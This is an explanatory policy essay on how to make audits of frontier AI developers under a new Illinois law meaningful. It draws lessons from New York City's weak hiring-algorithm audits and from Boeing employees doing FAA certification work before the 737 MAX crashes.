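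The second level would make the biggest difference to a handoff inside a company. At the first level, the auditor largely relies on what the company tells her. At the second, she reruns some of its tests and reads the release checklists and the records of who raised a concern with whom. OpenAI's public account of the GPT-4o case leaves out who received the testers' remark that the model felt slightly off. A second-level auditor could have found this out, but only if someone had written it down.

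Illinois caps a first fine at $1 million, which is no more than a second-level audit is likely to cost. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit, though the damage to its reputation might give it more.

An audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire when one of them no longer holds. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, whereas the Illinois requirement is annual.

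To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the companies they audit, and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient firm. From the third level up, someone other than the developer should pay for the audit. They also want a body that oversees auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In New York City, the weak audits came to light only because researchers and the comptroller checked them, which supports the case for such a body.

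Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and compulsory audits would bring such organisations work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it gives developers reason to question the price and scope of the audits. Developers could also repeat their security objections to embedded evaluators. The proposed solution is much the same, with auditors working on company premises or in secure test environments.

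### Boeing and the delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it. Under a programme mandated by Congress, the agency delegates some of that work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained. Boeing employees carried out checks on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries and wanted the aircraft finished.

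Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months, and its majority staff wrote the final report. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises the report's findings that intense production pressure and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing contributed to the faulty design of MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, and led the company to withhold crucial safety information. The report also criticised the conflicts of interest of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

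The pressure also reached the agency's own staff. FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Taking all the work back from Boeing would not have protected the experts from their managers.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work for makers of large airliners, and it penalises supervisors who interfere with them. A later Senate Commerce Committee report suggested that the reform had not solved the problem. Whistleblowers told the committee that FAA offices lacked staff to oversee manufacturers, and that delegated employees still risked undue pressure.

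The FAA has reasons to delegate checks to Boeing's employees. They know the aircraft best, and the agency would need far more engineers to check every part itself. Commercial flying is also very safe, with about one accident per two million flights when Raji and colleagues wrote. But aviation has detailed technical standards and a regulator with enough expertise to disagree with a manufacturer. An AI developer's auditor would have fewer such standards and less regulatory expertise to rely on.

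An outside audit firm is more independent than a developer's own employee because the developer can't block its auditors' promotions. But the fear of losing next year's contract puts similar, milder pressure on the firm.

### When an audit is more than a formality

New York City's law and the 737 MAX point to five conditions. The table compares the city's law with the Illinois Act.

| Condition | New York City's hiring law | Illinois Act |
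|---|---|---|
| The company does not decide whether it needs an audit | Not met; employers apply the definition themselves | Largely met; revenue decides which frontier developers qualify |
| Some results count as failing | Not met; no minimum impact ratio | Partly met; a developer can breach its own framework |
| The auditor sees the evidence she needs | Often not met; vendors hold the models and data | Met on paper, through rules on access |
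| The company does not control the auditor | Partly met; she may have no financial stake in the company, but the employer hires her | Partly met; conflict-of-interest screening, but the developer hires her |
| Someone who can impose consequences reads the report critically | Not met before 2026; promised since | Depends on the attorney general's staff |

Illinois did better on scope, but that won't help much if the attorney general's office lacks people who can read a technical report. New York City's enforcers missed at least 16 potential problems in audits far simpler than a review of a frontier model. The attorney general could hire specialists or ask a university laboratory to recheck a sample of the audits each year, as the comptroller's staff did.

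The developer's control over the auditor is the easiest weakness to correct by amending the Act. Legislators could let the attorney general choose each auditor from an approved list and require the developer to pay. Developers would object that few firms have the necessary skills, and that an official might choose one they don't trust with their secrets. Letting each developer reject one firm on the list would partly address the concern about secrets. The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious, because it could leave two or three firms checking all the developers.

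The first Illinois audits are due in 2028. Before then, auditors and the attorney general still have to agree on what counts as failing, and a developer with a vague framework has little reason to help them.
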